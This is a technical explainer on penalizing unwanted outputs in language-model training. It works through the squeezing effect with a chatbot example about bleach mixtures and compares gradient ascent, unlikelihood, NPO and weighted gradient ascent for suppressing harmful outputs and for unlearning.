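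Suppose the chatbot from the bathroom example recommends bleach and ammonia (harmful answer A) with probability 0.70, refuses with probability 0.20, recommends bleach and vinegar (harmful answer B) with probability 0.08, and gives safe, useful advice with probability 0.02. A reviewer objects to B, and the developer takes one step with η = 1, a large step that makes the effect easy to see. The four answers now have weights of 0.70 × e^0.70 = 1.410, 0.20 × e^0.20 = 0.244, 0.08 × e^-0.92 = 0.032 and 0.02 × e^0.02 = 0.020. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the second column of numbers in the table. All these figures are calculations, not measurements.

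| Answer | Before | One step against B | Rescaling without B | One step against A | Rescaling without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | 0.700 | 0.826 | 0.761 | 0.596 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0.200 | 0.143 | 0.217 | 0.281 | 0.667 |
| Harmful B | 0.080 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.267 |
| Other safe answer | 0.020 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.067 |
| Total harmful | 0.780 | 0.845 | 0.761 | 0.696 | 0.267 |

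The step against B cuts B's probability by about three quarters, as intended. But total harm rises from 0.78 to 0.845, because answer A gains more than B loses. Slightly more than half of A's gain comes from the refusal and the useful answer, which nobody objected to. Rescaling would have raised both and slightly reduced total harm.

Repeating the step makes this worse. After three steps against B, B's probability is 0.0005, the refusal's has fallen to 0.037, and total harm has reached 0.961. Three steps against A instead would reduce total harm to 0.375 and make the refusal the most likely answer, at 0.599.

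### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this pattern the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, but if it runs for too long on a fixed set of pairs, even the preferred answers become less likely. They argue that this happens because pushing down the rejected answers moves probability to whatever the model already favoured, which need not be the preferred answer.

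Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes the effect for a simplified network in which only the last layer learns. The logits move as above, except that the length of the internal feature vector also scales the step. A step against y always lowers the probability of y and raises that of the most likely other output. Ren adds that likely outputs tend to gain while unlikely ones lose, and that this effect tends to be stronger when the distribution is already concentrated and when y was already unlikely.

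A short calculation explains all three tendencies. Let C be the sum of the squared probabilities of all outputs. For a small step against y, the probability of another output j changes by about

η p_j [p_j - (C - p_y)].

So output j gains only if its probability exceeds the threshold C - p_y. In the example, C is 0.537, so when the developer penalizes B, the threshold is 0.457 and only answer A exceeds it. When the developer penalizes A, the threshold is -0.163, so every other answer gains. The threshold is never positive when y is the most likely output, because C cannot exceed the largest probability. The threshold rises as y becomes less likely and as the distribution becomes more concentrated, since concentration increases C. If all outputs are equally likely, the threshold is zero and the others gain equally, as they would under rescaling.

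The effect is therefore worst when the penalized output has almost disappeared. Penalizing it frees hardly any probability, but the logit of every other output j still rises by η p_j, regardless of which rare output the developer penalizes. Suppose rescaling has already reduced B to practically zero, leaving A at 0.761, the refusal at 0.217 and the useful answer at 0.022. One more step against B, again with η = 1, changes these to 0.848, 0.141 and 0.012, so the total probability of a harmful output rises by almost nine percentage points.

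Ren offers an intuition for this. An output's probability is its exponentiated logit divided by the sum of the exponentiated logits of all outputs, so training can lower the probability by shrinking the numerator or enlarging the denominator. If y has a logit of -10 and another output has a logit of 10, the second output supplies almost the whole sum. Raising its logit therefore enlarges the denominator far more than raising any other would, so it receives most of the gradient's upward push.

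At the other extreme, gradient ascent is slow to suppress an output that the model is almost certain to produce. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (RRV, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if the model gives the sampled token a probability of 1 - ε, one small step changes that probability by an amount proportional to ε². A harmful token with a probability of 0.99 would lose only about 0.0001η from one step, compared with 0.25η if it shared the probability equally with one other token.

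RRV and colleagues also show that when a few tokens hold most of the probability, a step against one of them moves its probability mainly to the others. They count this as an advantage. Their method first trains a model on several correct ways to solve each problem, so that when reinforcement learning later penalizes one approach, the probability goes to other valid approaches. The arithmetic is the same as in the chatbot example, where the dominant alternative to B was dangerous, but RRV and colleagues try to make sure that the dominant alternatives are good.

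A positive example can cancel the squeeze. If a developer raises a preferred answer and lowers an unwanted one with equal strength, the positive step cancels the +η p_j terms from the negative step. The preferred logit rises by η, the unwanted logit falls by η, and the others don't move. Ren notes that this seems to predict no squeezing in DPO, although experiments show that squeezing occurs. This is probably because language models choose one token at a time. Two answers to the same prompt share a context only until they differ. After that, the positive and negative steps act on different contexts, such as "I think" and "I don't believe", and no longer cancel. Training with only negative feedback has no positive step, so it lacks even this partial cancellation.

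### When a push against harm increases total harm

The example raises the question of when penalizing a harmful output makes a model more harmful overall. An identity in *F-GRPO* by Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) makes this easy to calculate. For small changes Δz in the logits, the total probability of any set of outputs changes by

Σ_{i in the set} p_i Δz_i - (probability of the set) × Σ_{all j} p_j Δz_j.

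The first term is the direct effect of moving the logits in the set. The second reflects the softmax, which takes probability from the set if logits elsewhere rise.

Plyusov and colleagues use the identity to study rewards for correct answers. The condition below does not appear in their paper; it comes from inserting a gradient ascent step into their identity. Let the set be all harmful outputs, with a total probability of h. Let U be the sum of their squared probabilities, and let S now be the same sum over the safe outputs. For a step against a harmful output y, the first sum is η(U - p_y) and the sum over all outputs is η(U + S - p_y). The change in total harm is therefore

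η[(1 - h)(U - p_y) - hS],

and harm rises whenever

(1 - h)(U - p_y) > hS.

For the chatbot, U is 0.70² + 0.08² = 0.496 and S is 0.20² + 0.02² = 0.040. A step against B makes the left side 0.092 and the right side 0.032, so harm rises by about 0.060η. The table shows an exact rise of 0.065 for η = 1. A step against A makes the left side negative, so harm must fall.

Total harm can rise only if p_y is smaller than U. Since U cannot exceed the probability of the most likely harmful output, a small step against that output always reduces total harm. Penalizing a less likely harmful output while a more likely one remains can increase it. A developer who works from complaints can easily do this, because users may report an unusual and shocking answer more readily than a common one.

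The condition also depends on how the safe probability is divided. In the example, most of it belongs to one refusal. If 22 different safe answers had a probability of 0.01 each, S would fall from 0.040 to 0.002, and a step against B would raise harm by 0.090η instead of 0.060η. Many unlikely safe answers together gain less probability from the step than one likely harmful answer. This probably favours stock refusals over useful advice, since refusals tend to begin with the same few words while good advice can begin in many ways.

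### Penalizing what the model actually produces

A fixed list of harmful outputs can contain any mixture of likely and unlikely ones. On-policy training chooses differently, because the model produces its likely outputs more often and the developer therefore penalizes them more often. Suppose the developer samples one answer at a time and takes a small step against it if it is harmful. To find the expected change in total harm, multiply the change for each harmful output y by p_y and add the results:

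expected change in harm = -η[(1 - h)²U + h²S].

Both terms in the brackets are positive as long as the model gives some probability to harmful outputs and some to safe ones. Penalizing every harmful output whenever the model produces it therefore reduces total harm on average. This result also comes from calculating the softmax step, not from a published finding. For the chatbot, the expected change is -0.049η per sample. Steps against B still raise harm, but the model produces A almost nine times as often as B. Penalizing outputs from a list that contained A and B once each would change harm by an average of only -0.008η per step.

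With on-policy sampling, h falls on average because the average step is ordinary gradient descent on h. The expected change in h is therefore -η times the squared length of its gradient, provided the steps are small. This also holds when outputs share parameters, as long as h is defined over the prompts from which the developer samples. h could still rise on other prompts.

The result also doesn't show which safe outputs benefit. On-policy training of the chatbot initially increases the probability of the refusal by about 23% of its current value per unit of η, and that of the useful answer by only about 9%. In this example, reducing harm also increases the share of harmless responses that are refusals.

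The guarantee requires a detector that recognizes every harmful output. Suppose it misses some. Let d be the total probability of the harmful outputs it detects, D the sum of their squared probabilities, and M the same sum over the harmful outputs it misses. The expected change in total harm becomes

η[(1 - h)dM - (1 - h)(1 - d)D - hdS].

The first term is positive, and it can outweigh the others when the missed probability is concentrated in a few outputs. If the chatbot's detector recognizes only the advice about vinegar, total harm rises by about 0.005η per sample.

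A much better detector can fail in the same way. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer with probability 0.30, 40 other harmful answers with probability 0.01 each, and 30 safe answers with probability 0.01 each. The detector always misses the first answer but catches the other 40. It therefore recognizes 57% of the harmful output, yet total harm rises by about 0.009η per sample. Removing the detected answers and rescaling the remaining probabilities would have reduced harm from 0.70 to 0.50. Detected harm still falls on average, by the same argument as before, so the developer's monitoring would show progress while the model became more harmful.

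Plyusov and colleagues discuss a related problem in reinforcement learning, where a batch of sampled answers receives both rewards and penalties. Using an expression from earlier work, they split the change in the total probability of correct answers into three terms. The terms for rewarding sampled correct answers and penalizing sampled wrong ones can never lower the total. The third term comes from unsampled answers and can raise or lower the total. If the batch contains only penalties, this term lowers the total when the probability of unsampled answers is concentrated in wrong ones, as when the developer happens to sample B but not A. The term shrinks as batches grow and fewer likely answers are missing.

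They also simulated a softmax over 128,000 options, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct options rose at every batch size, but at intermediate sizes it became concentrated in a small subset of them while the others lost probability. Very small and very large batches preserved more of the correct options. The simulation used rewards as well as penalties, so it doesn't test negative-only training directly, but it shows that the total can rise while many good outputs become much less likely.

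### Outputs that share parameters

The calculations so far, apart from the gradient argument for on-policy training, assume that training can move each logit separately. In real networks the outputs share parameters, so pushing one output down also directly affects outputs that the network represents similarly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* expresses the effect on another output as a product of three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and the training signal, the similarity of the two outputs as measured by their gradients, and a softmax correction. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same decomposition to over-refusal, where training on one prompt changes the response to a different one. Its analysis covers only the first token of each response to keep the calculation manageable.

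Suppose the answers in the example can also be similar to each other, where a similarity of 0.5 between two answers means that a direct push on one logit also moves the other half as much in the same direction. The table shows the result of one step against B with η = 1.

| Similarity | Harmful A | Refusal | Harmful B | Other safe answer | Total harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.826 | 0.143 | 0.019 | 0.012 | 0.845 |
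| 0.5 between B and A | 0.742 | 0.204 | 0.038 | 0.017 | 0.779 |
| 0.8 between B and A | 0.678 | 0.245 | 0.056 | 0.020 | 0.734 |
| 0.5 between B and the refusal | 0.870 | 0.095 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.892 |

If the two pieces of dangerous advice are similar enough, pushing B down also pushes A down, and total harm falls. If B is similar to the refusal, the same step makes the model more harmful than the separate-logits calculation predicts. This is a realistic risk, because a refusal that explains why mixing bleach and vinegar is dangerous shares many words with the advice to mix them.

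Ren concludes that the squeeze's effect on another response depends on how severely it hit the penalized response, how similar the two responses are, and how much probability the model currently gives the other one. These calculations describe a single step, and Ren acknowledges that interactions over many steps are harder to analyse.

The effect also depends on whether the outputs are whole answers or single tokens. If every complete answer had its own logit, gradient ascent would behave almost like rescaling, because a whole answer has such a small probability that the term η p_j is negligible. But language models generate individual tokens, and at many positions a few tokens hold most of the probability. The squeeze acts at those positions and can accumulate over a long answer.

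### Evidence from trained models

Measurements on real models mostly match the simplified picture. *Gradient-Gated DPO* tracks a 410-million-parameter language model during DPO training on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The log-probability of the rejected answers fell by 26.35, as intended, but that of the preferred answers also fell by 11.90, making them roughly 150,000 times less likely. The log-probability of the model's most likely outputs rose by 5.85, while that of unrelated responses fell by 27.55. DPO also pushes preferred answers up, so the squeeze must have been strong enough to outweigh that push.

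The same paper tests whether the harm comes from pushing down answers that are already unlikely. It adds a gate that weakens the push against a rejected answer once the typical probability of its tokens drops below about 0.1. With the gate, the log-probability of the preferred answers rose by 1.17 instead of falling, and unrelated responses lost only 1.42. This supports the prediction that the harm comes mainly from penalizing outputs that have almost disappeared. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the gate also prolongs the positive push on preferred answers. The gap between preferred and rejected answers still grew, but by 8.48 instead of 14.45.

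*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process both images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already distinguishes well from preferred ones. DPO automatically weakens its updates on pairs containing these answers, but the paper argues that the updates often still push the rejected answer down too hard.

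Probability taken from one output can also go to outputs other than the most likely one. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) reports that preference training can lower the probability of both answers in a pair and raise the probability of responses outside the training data, which may be good or bad. The outcome depended on the dataset's size and composition and on the initial model. A calculation with four separate logits cannot represent these factors, so it cannot predict where the probability will go in a particular model.

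In *Distillation as Probability Transport*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on its own generated text, using a teacher model to score each token. A negative score produces the update described above, in which the student's own probabilities determine where the freed probability goes. By their measure, 68.3% of the redistribution leaked to tokens other than those that should have gained probability according to the teacher's probabilities. When they paired each token that should lose probability with one that should gain it, and trained only on the difference between the two, leakage fell to 13.8%.

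They also tested whether performance depends on which tokens gain the probability that the penalized tokens lose. They changed only the tokens that were supposed to gain, keeping the penalized tokens and the intended size of the updates the same. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 62.72% with random tokens, 63.72% with random tokens similar in rank and frequency to the teacher's choices, and 64.43% with the tokens that the teacher rated higher than the student did. The differences are small, but they come only from the choice of which tokens should gain. Identifying the tokens that the teacher rated higher required its full set of probabilities, which negative feedback does not provide.

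## Choosing a penalty for a language model

Gradient ascent pushes hard even against an output that has almost disappeared, which is when the squeezing effect is worst. Other penalties weaken the push at some point. For a single marked token with probability p, the gradient of every loss in this section is the gradient of log p multiplied by some weight w. One step therefore moves every logit w times as far as gradient ascent would, lowering the marked token's logit by η w (1 - p) and raising that of every other token j by η w p_j. The penalty determines how strong the push is at each probability, and so when it effectively stops, but it doesn't change the proportions in which one step moves the logits. If a small step of gradient ascent against some token would increase total harm, a small step of any other penalty would too.

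### Negative likelihood

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) tries to stop small dialogue models from giving malicious replies such as "you are stupid". Its loss is log p, the log-likelihood of the unwanted reply, so the gradient on the logit is 1 - p. Negative training is an earlier name for gradient ascent.

He and Glass derived their penalty from the probability that the model's own reply is unwanted. Lowering that probability is on-policy training, in which the average update shrinks as the unwanted reply becomes rare. But malicious replies were too rare to collect by sampling, so they wrote a list of 500 and used a search algorithm to find, for each one, an input that made the model likely to give it. With a fixed list, the updates don't shrink this way, because a reply gets the same weight however unlikely it has become.

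Two additions made up for this. The first was a stopping rule under which training pushed against a reply only while its words were more likely than the model's average word on ordinary test data. The second was to alternate the negative steps with ordinary training on normal conversations, because negative training alone did not preserve the model's performance.

For a model trained on technical support chats, the share of listed replies that the search could trigger fell from 16.4% to 0%, and the share on a separate list of similar replies fell from 12.6% to 2%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 59.5 to 60.4. The results were worse for a model trained on film subtitles. The share fell from 40.7% to 5.8% on the training list and from 36.6% to 12.2% on the separate one, while perplexity rose from 70.8 to 77.9.

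When the penalty failed, it was usually because it made common words too unlikely. Nearly every malicious reply contains words like "you" and "are", so the penalty lowered their probability each time, and they sometimes became unlikely in normal text as well. In a second experiment, He and Glass penalized dull replies that the model gave too often, such as "I don't know". Every penalized reply ended with the end-of-sentence token, which became so unlikely that the model rambled on ungrammatically.

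### Unlikelihood

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. Their unlikelihood loss is

-log(1 - p),

the same formula as in negative learning for classifiers. Its weight is w = p/(1 - p), so the push on the marked logit is simply p. At p = 0.5, gradient ascent and unlikelihood both push with a strength of 0.5. At p = 0.01, gradient ascent pushes with 0.99 and unlikelihood with 0.01.

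The difference is large over a whole training run. The next table gives the approximate number of steps each penalty needs, calculated for a case where there are only two options, their logits move separately, and η is 0.1.

| Fall in the marked token's probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.5 | 510 | 28 |
| 0.5 to 0.01 | 28 | 510 |
| 0.01 to 0.001 | 12 | 4,500 |

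Unlikelihood quickly lowers the probability of a token that the model is almost certain to produce, while gradient ascent does so slowly. But unlikelihood makes little further progress once that probability falls to about 1%. That is harmless for a repeated word but may be far too high for the word that completes a recipe for toxic gas, since the model would still give the recipe about once in every hundred times it reached that point.

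Welleck and colleagues needed no annotators, because they penalized every token that had already appeared in the preceding text, except the correct next one. They did need the correct next token, whose probability they raised in the same step. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, 44.2% of the four-word sequences in their baseline model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. This token-level training reduced the share to 28.3%. Another 1,500 updates, about half of them penalizing repeats in continuations the model had just generated, lowered it to 5.8%. Perplexity rose only from 25.6 to 26.7.

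Unlikelihood also raises the logits of tokens unrelated to the fault. Let p be the probability of the penalized token and p_i the probability of an unrelated one. In the combined loss, raising the correct token lowers the unrelated logit by p_i, and the penalty raises it by p_i × p/(1 - p). If the two parts have equal weights, the logit rises overall whenever p is above 0.5. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attributes part of the remaining repetition to this side effect, because a token raised by accident can become the next one to repeat. Negative-only training has no correct token to raise, so the unrelated logits rise at every value of p.

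Jiang and colleagues also point out that unlikelihood may fail to lower a marked token's probability when several tokens are marked at once. Suppose two marked tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The penalty on the first raises the second's logit by 0.2 × 0.6/0.4 = 0.30, while the second's own penalty lowers it by only 0.20, so the second token becomes more likely, at least until the first has fallen. A developer can avoid this by penalizing the combined probability P of all marked tokens with the loss -log(1 - P). Each marked token's logit then falls by that token's probability.

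Jiang and colleagues' remedy compares each marked token directly with the correct one and leaves the other logits alone. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, repeats made up 50.9% of four-token sequences after ordinary training, 33.9% after token-level unlikelihood, 14.4% when training on generated text was added, and 0.8% with their method. But perplexity on short passages rose from 26.0 to 64.0. The method also requires a correct token at every position, which negative feedback alone doesn't provide.

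### Gradient ascent and collapse into nonsense

Later work on unlearning (removing specified content from a trained model) used log p as a loss, with no stopping rule for individual outputs. This loss has no lower bound. Reducing p from 1 to 10^-6 lowers it by 13.8, and reducing p from 10^-6 to 10^-12 lowers it by another 13.8, although no user would notice the second change. The push stays close to 1 at these low probabilities, so training continues to alter the model long after the output has stopped appearing.

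In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to a model with about a billion parameters, using TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors. When they asked what one author's parents did for a living, the model answered "always always always" and kept repeating the word. It scored zero, the best possible score, on all three standard measures of forgetting because its reply had nothing in common with the original answer.

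Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, show why the loss cannot prevent this. They measured the log-likelihood of two replies to a TOFU question under the original model. A fluent but wrong reply, from a model that had never seen the author in question, scored -1.00. A reply from a collapsed model, which repeated "keen", scored -1.50. Selecting the reply with the lowest score would therefore favor the gibberish. Lu and colleagues add that the lowest possible score is not the right target, because a model that has never seen the unwanted text can still predict some of its sentences quite well when they resemble ordinary ones.

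The squeezing effect is a likely reason that a collapsed model settles on a single word, because the token that gains probability need not be related to the prompt, but this explanation is less certain. Because contexts share parameters, the word can then spread to answers that nobody wanted to change.

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured the damage at each step of unlearning in a model with 7 billion parameters. They took the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary loss on either the targeted or the retained data. A negative product means the step makes the model worse on that data. Under gradient ascent, the product became strongly negative for both sets of data, mostly between steps 20 and 40 of about 60. The damage was greater in the layers nearest the input than in the middle and later ones.

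Wang and colleagues attribute the damage to a factor of 1/p, which appears because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p. The gradient of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 - p), so the factors of p cancel and leave 1 - p. The push on a rare token is therefore bounded, but it stays near full strength when it should have faded.

### Negative preference optimization

The loss that Zhang and colleagues propose in *Negative Preference Optimization* depends on r, the probability of the whole unwanted answer divided by its probability under the reference model. The NPO loss is

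(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive setting. To find the weight, note that r^β = exp(β log r), so its derivative with respect to log p is β r^β. The derivative of the loss is therefore

w = (2/β) × β r^β/(1 + r^β) = 2r^β/(1 + r^β).

Both r and w start at 1, so the first step is exactly gradient ascent. As r falls towards zero, so does w, and the loss can't fall below zero. If β is close to zero, w stays close to 1 for a long time, and NPO behaves much like gradient ascent.

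The weight can fade slowly when β is small. With β = 0.1 and r = 10^-10, r^β is 0.1 and w is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. The answer has become ten billion times less likely, yet the push still has almost a fifth of its original strength. With β = 1, w would be practically zero.

Zhang and colleagues studied the speed of collapse in a much simpler model, a logistic regression whose unwanted examples barely overlap. They proved that under gradient ascent, the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. NPO therefore drifts far more slowly, but a logarithm has no upper limit, so the theorem doesn't show that the drift ever stops. The theorem also doesn't cover language models.

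Zhang and colleagues ran their TOFU experiments on a chat model with 7 billion parameters, aiming to make it behave like a model trained without the targeted authors. They counted a p-value above 0.05 on a statistical test comparing the two models as success. When removing 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. At 5%, only versions of NPO passed the test, and at 10%, only NPO with a retain set both passed and kept most of the model's general ability. With a heavier weight on the retain set, NPO passed even when removing 90% of the authors.

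The retain set protected unrelated answers, and in the 10% task, raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, though a weight of 5 made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which would explain why their model gave fluent but wrong replies about the removed authors instead of gibberish. Such replies suit unlearning, but in safety advice a fluent wrong answer could be as dangerous as the original.

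### Weighted gradient ascent

Wang and colleagues proposed weighted gradient ascent (WGA) about a year after NPO. It multiplies the log-probability of each token by

w = p^α,

where α controls how quickly the push fades. With α = 0, this is gradient ascent. With α = 1 and the weight held fixed during each step, the gradient is that of p itself, and the push on the logit is p(1 - p). The factor p restores, for each token, the fading that He and Glass had in their derivation and lost when they used a fixed list. For positive α, a step is the same as a step on the loss p^α/α, which can't fall below zero.

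WGA needs no reference model, but Wang and colleagues found that it was still important to add a term that preserves other behaviour. In their measurements, WGA harmed performance on other data considerably less than gradient ascent did, relative to its effect on the targeted data. They attribute the improvement to a form of early stopping, and report that plain gradient ascent can also do more good than harm if it isn't taken too far.

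The next table compares each penalty's push on the logit of a single marked token. For NPO, the token's probability under the reference model is 0.99.

| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | NPO, β = 0.1 | WGA, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.000001 |

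For a single token, NPO with this β is similar to gradient ascent. WGA changes a token's probability slowly when it is near 0 or 1, so it may barely affect a harmful token that the model is almost certain to produce. A smaller α makes WGA's updates shrink more gradually as the probability falls.

### How NPO compares with later methods

Zhang and colleagues could claim the best results on TOFU in 2024. In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared many ways of weighting the push and found that separate weights for each token often work better than the single weight for the whole answer that NPO uses. Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that WGA is more effective than NPO. Yang and colleagues also found that the weights shouldn't vary too much or too little. If they differ sharply between tokens, the model keeps too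 much of the unwanted content, and if they are nearly uniform, it loses too much of everything else. This matches the formula for WGA, where a large α weakens the push early and α = 0 never weakens it.

The floor on NPO's loss also solves only part of the problem. Lu and colleagues object that a bounded loss is still lowest for the least likely text, so it can lead to gibberish. Li and colleagues found the opposite failure, in which an NPO model gave the supposedly removed answer in different words. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked for each removed fact in many different wordings and counted it as forgotten only if every attempt failed. This stricter test raised measured accuracy on the supposedly forgotten facts by up to 43%, and NPO-type methods were among those that looked weaker. The 2024 scores came from a more lenient test and probably overstate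 how much NPO removed.

NPO is therefore a reasonable baseline and clearly better than unrestrained gradient ascent, but it is no longer the obvious first choice. All of these comparisons are about forgetting facts, and the penalties might rank differently for suppressing harmful behaviour.

### One weight per token or per answer

With gradient ascent, penalizing a whole answer has the same effect as penalizing each of its tokens, because the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Unlikelihood, however, has to be applied to individual tokens. Applied to a whole answer of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, it would have a weight of about 0.00003 from the start and hardly change the model. The sequence-level training of Welleck and colleagues also penalizes individual tokens, and is called sequence-level only because those tokens come from text the model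 has generated.

NPO can use a single weight for answers of any length because it compares each answer's current probability with its earlier one. But the same ratio r corresponds to a much larger drop per token in a short answer than in a long one. If the drop is spread evenly across tokens, r = 10^-10 leaves each token with 10% of its old probability in a ten-token answer and 79% in a hundred-token answer.

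This can make NPO stop too early on long answers. With β = 0.1, w falls to 0.01 when r is about 10^-23. If that fall were spread evenly over a hundred tokens, each token's probability would drop from 0.9 to 0.53. The push would have almost ended, but every token would still be the most likely at its position, so greedy decoding would reproduce the answer word for word. Actual falls are uneven, because the push of w(1 - p) is stronger on less likely tokens. Even so, a single weight can be equally small whether the dangerous word has become rare or only a few harmless words have. For long answers, a developer should either use weights for individual tokens or check the probabilities of the dangerous words directly.

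### Which tokens to mark and where to begin

A reviewer usually objects to a whole answer, but only a few of its tokens are at fault. To limit the damage to common words, He and Glass exempted seven frequent tokens from the penalty, so in "I hate you" only "hate" was penalized. In the experiment on dull replies, they reduced the penalty on the end-of-sentence token to a tenth. Removing that penalty entirely made the replies extremely short.

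The choice of penalty affects which tokens are pushed down hardest. Suppose that in "Mix bleach with ammonia", the model gives "with" a probability of 0.98 and "ammonia" a probability of 0.3, each given the words before it. Unlikelihood pushes against "with" at a strength of 0.98 and against "ammonia" at only 0.3, although "with" is harmless. Gradient ascent does better, with strengths of 0.02 and 0.7. WGA with α = 1 gives 0.02 and 0.21. Unlikelihood applied to a whole answer can therefore push mostly against predictable grammatical words.

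Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that this example is typical. They hand-labelled the tokens that carried the meaning of TOFU answers and found that these tended to be the less likely ones. They then tested three sets of weights on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 1% of the data to remove. Fixed extra weight on the labelled tokens gave an extraction score of 0.092 on the unwanted answers, where lower is better, and 0.408 on the retained ones, where higher is better. Weights that shrink as a token becomes less likely gave 0.057 and 0.386. Multiplying the two sets gave 0.065 and 0.428, so adding the hand labels to the shrinking weights preserved more of the retained answers but removed slightly less of the unwanted ones.

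The sources don't directly test where a marked span should begin, but the way language models generate text suggests an answer. Penalizing a token changes its probability after the words that precede it. If the span begins at "Mix", training also discourages harmless answers that start with that word. If it begins at "ammonia", the model can still write "Mix bleach with" and could continue with "vinegar", which is also dangerous. The span should probably begin at the first token after which most continuations are dangerous. Here that is "bleach" or "with", depending on how often the model recommends mixing bleach with plain water.

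The end of the span is easier to choose. Once the answer has named ammonia, words such as "in a bucket" add little danger, and penalizing them mostly damages the model's ordinary language. If the answer goes on to introduce a new danger, that danger should have its own mark.

### Learning rate

Penalties often need a lower learning rate than ordinary training. Jiang and colleagues trained most of their models at 10^-5, but had to use 10^-6 when they applied unlikelihood to generated text. At the higher rate, the model produced long ungrammatical repetitions, which the penalty was meant to remove. In a small classification experiment, Zhang and colleagues found gradient ascent so sensitive to the learning rate that they had to choose one that kept training stable for the full 2,000 steps.

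The optimizer can also undo some of the fading. Most of these experiments on large models used AdamW or a similar method, which divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. Zhang and colleagues note that AdamW's updates do not depend on the overall scale of the loss. If every gradient shrinks by the same factor, then, the steps eventually return to their former size. A penalty whose gradients shrink may therefore continue to change the model. A retain loss should reduce this problem, because its gradients keep the running average up while the penalty fades. A developer who trains on negatives alone would be safer lowering the learning rate over time and checking that the parameters stop moving.

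### When to stop

The loss on the listed outputs is a poor guide to when to stop training. With gradient ascent, it keeps falling as the model collapses. It can also reach a good value while the model still produces harmful outputs, which is why Yao and colleagues kept training until their model gave only blank replies. Stopping earlier would have prevented the blank replies but left the harmful outputs. There may be no good point to stop gradient ascent if the list doesn't cover enough of the unwanted behaviour.

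A good time to stop gradient ascent, if one exists, is hard to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied greatly between tasks and followed no clear pattern. NPO plateaued after several passes through the data and stayed there, so the exact stopping time matters less. This stability may be its most useful property in practice.

He and Glass's rule is worth copying for other penalties because it applies to each output separately. A developer can stop penalizing an answer once its words are no more likely than those of ordinary text, and continue with the others. This limits how far even gradient ascent lowers an answer's probability, and it avoids penalizing outputs that are already very unlikely, which contributes to the squeezing effect. The threshold should be lower for a dangerous instruction than for an insult. The rule doesn't cover unlisted answers, so the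 developer should also sample new answers at regular intervals, both to the prompts that caused trouble and to ordinary ones. Harmful answers to the troublesome prompts are a reason to extend the list, and odd or repetitive answers to ordinary prompts are a reason to return to an earlier copy of the model.

| Penalty | What its developers added to the negatives | Is the loss bounded below? | Typical failure |
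|---|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood, log p | Normal conversations and a stopping rule | No | Common words and sentence endings become too rare |
| Unlikelihood, -log(1 - p) | The correct next token | Yes | Progress nearly ends while the token is still possible; unrelated tokens rise |
| Gradient ascent, log p | Nothing in its plain form | No | Collapse into repeated words or blank replies |
| NPO, (2/β) log(1 + r^β) | A reference model, and a retain set for the best results | Yes | Rephrased answers; slow drift if β is small |
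| WGA, p^α log p with fixed weights | A term that preserves other behaviour | Yes, for positive α | Weak push on tokens that are almost certain or already rare |

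## When penalizing wrong answers is enough

The best evidence for negative-only training comes from mathematics, where a program can check every answer. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models on math problems by penalizing wrong answers and ignoring right ones. The models improved about as much as under standard methods that also reward right answers. In other experiments, penalties suppressed right answers or helped to destroy the model, so it matters how the successful case differed.

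### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues start from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model samples an answer, and a program gives it a reward of +1 if it is right and -1 if it is wrong. For each problem, training maximizes the expected reward,

(total probability of right answers) - (total probability of wrong answers).

This objective splits into two terms. Positive sample reinforcement makes sampled right answers more likely, and negative sample reinforcement makes sampled wrong answers less likely.

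Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on the 7,500 problems in the MATH data set, sampling eight answers to each of 1,024 problems at a time. For comparison, they used PPO and GRPO, two common algorithms that learn from both right and wrong answers. PPO trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same problem.

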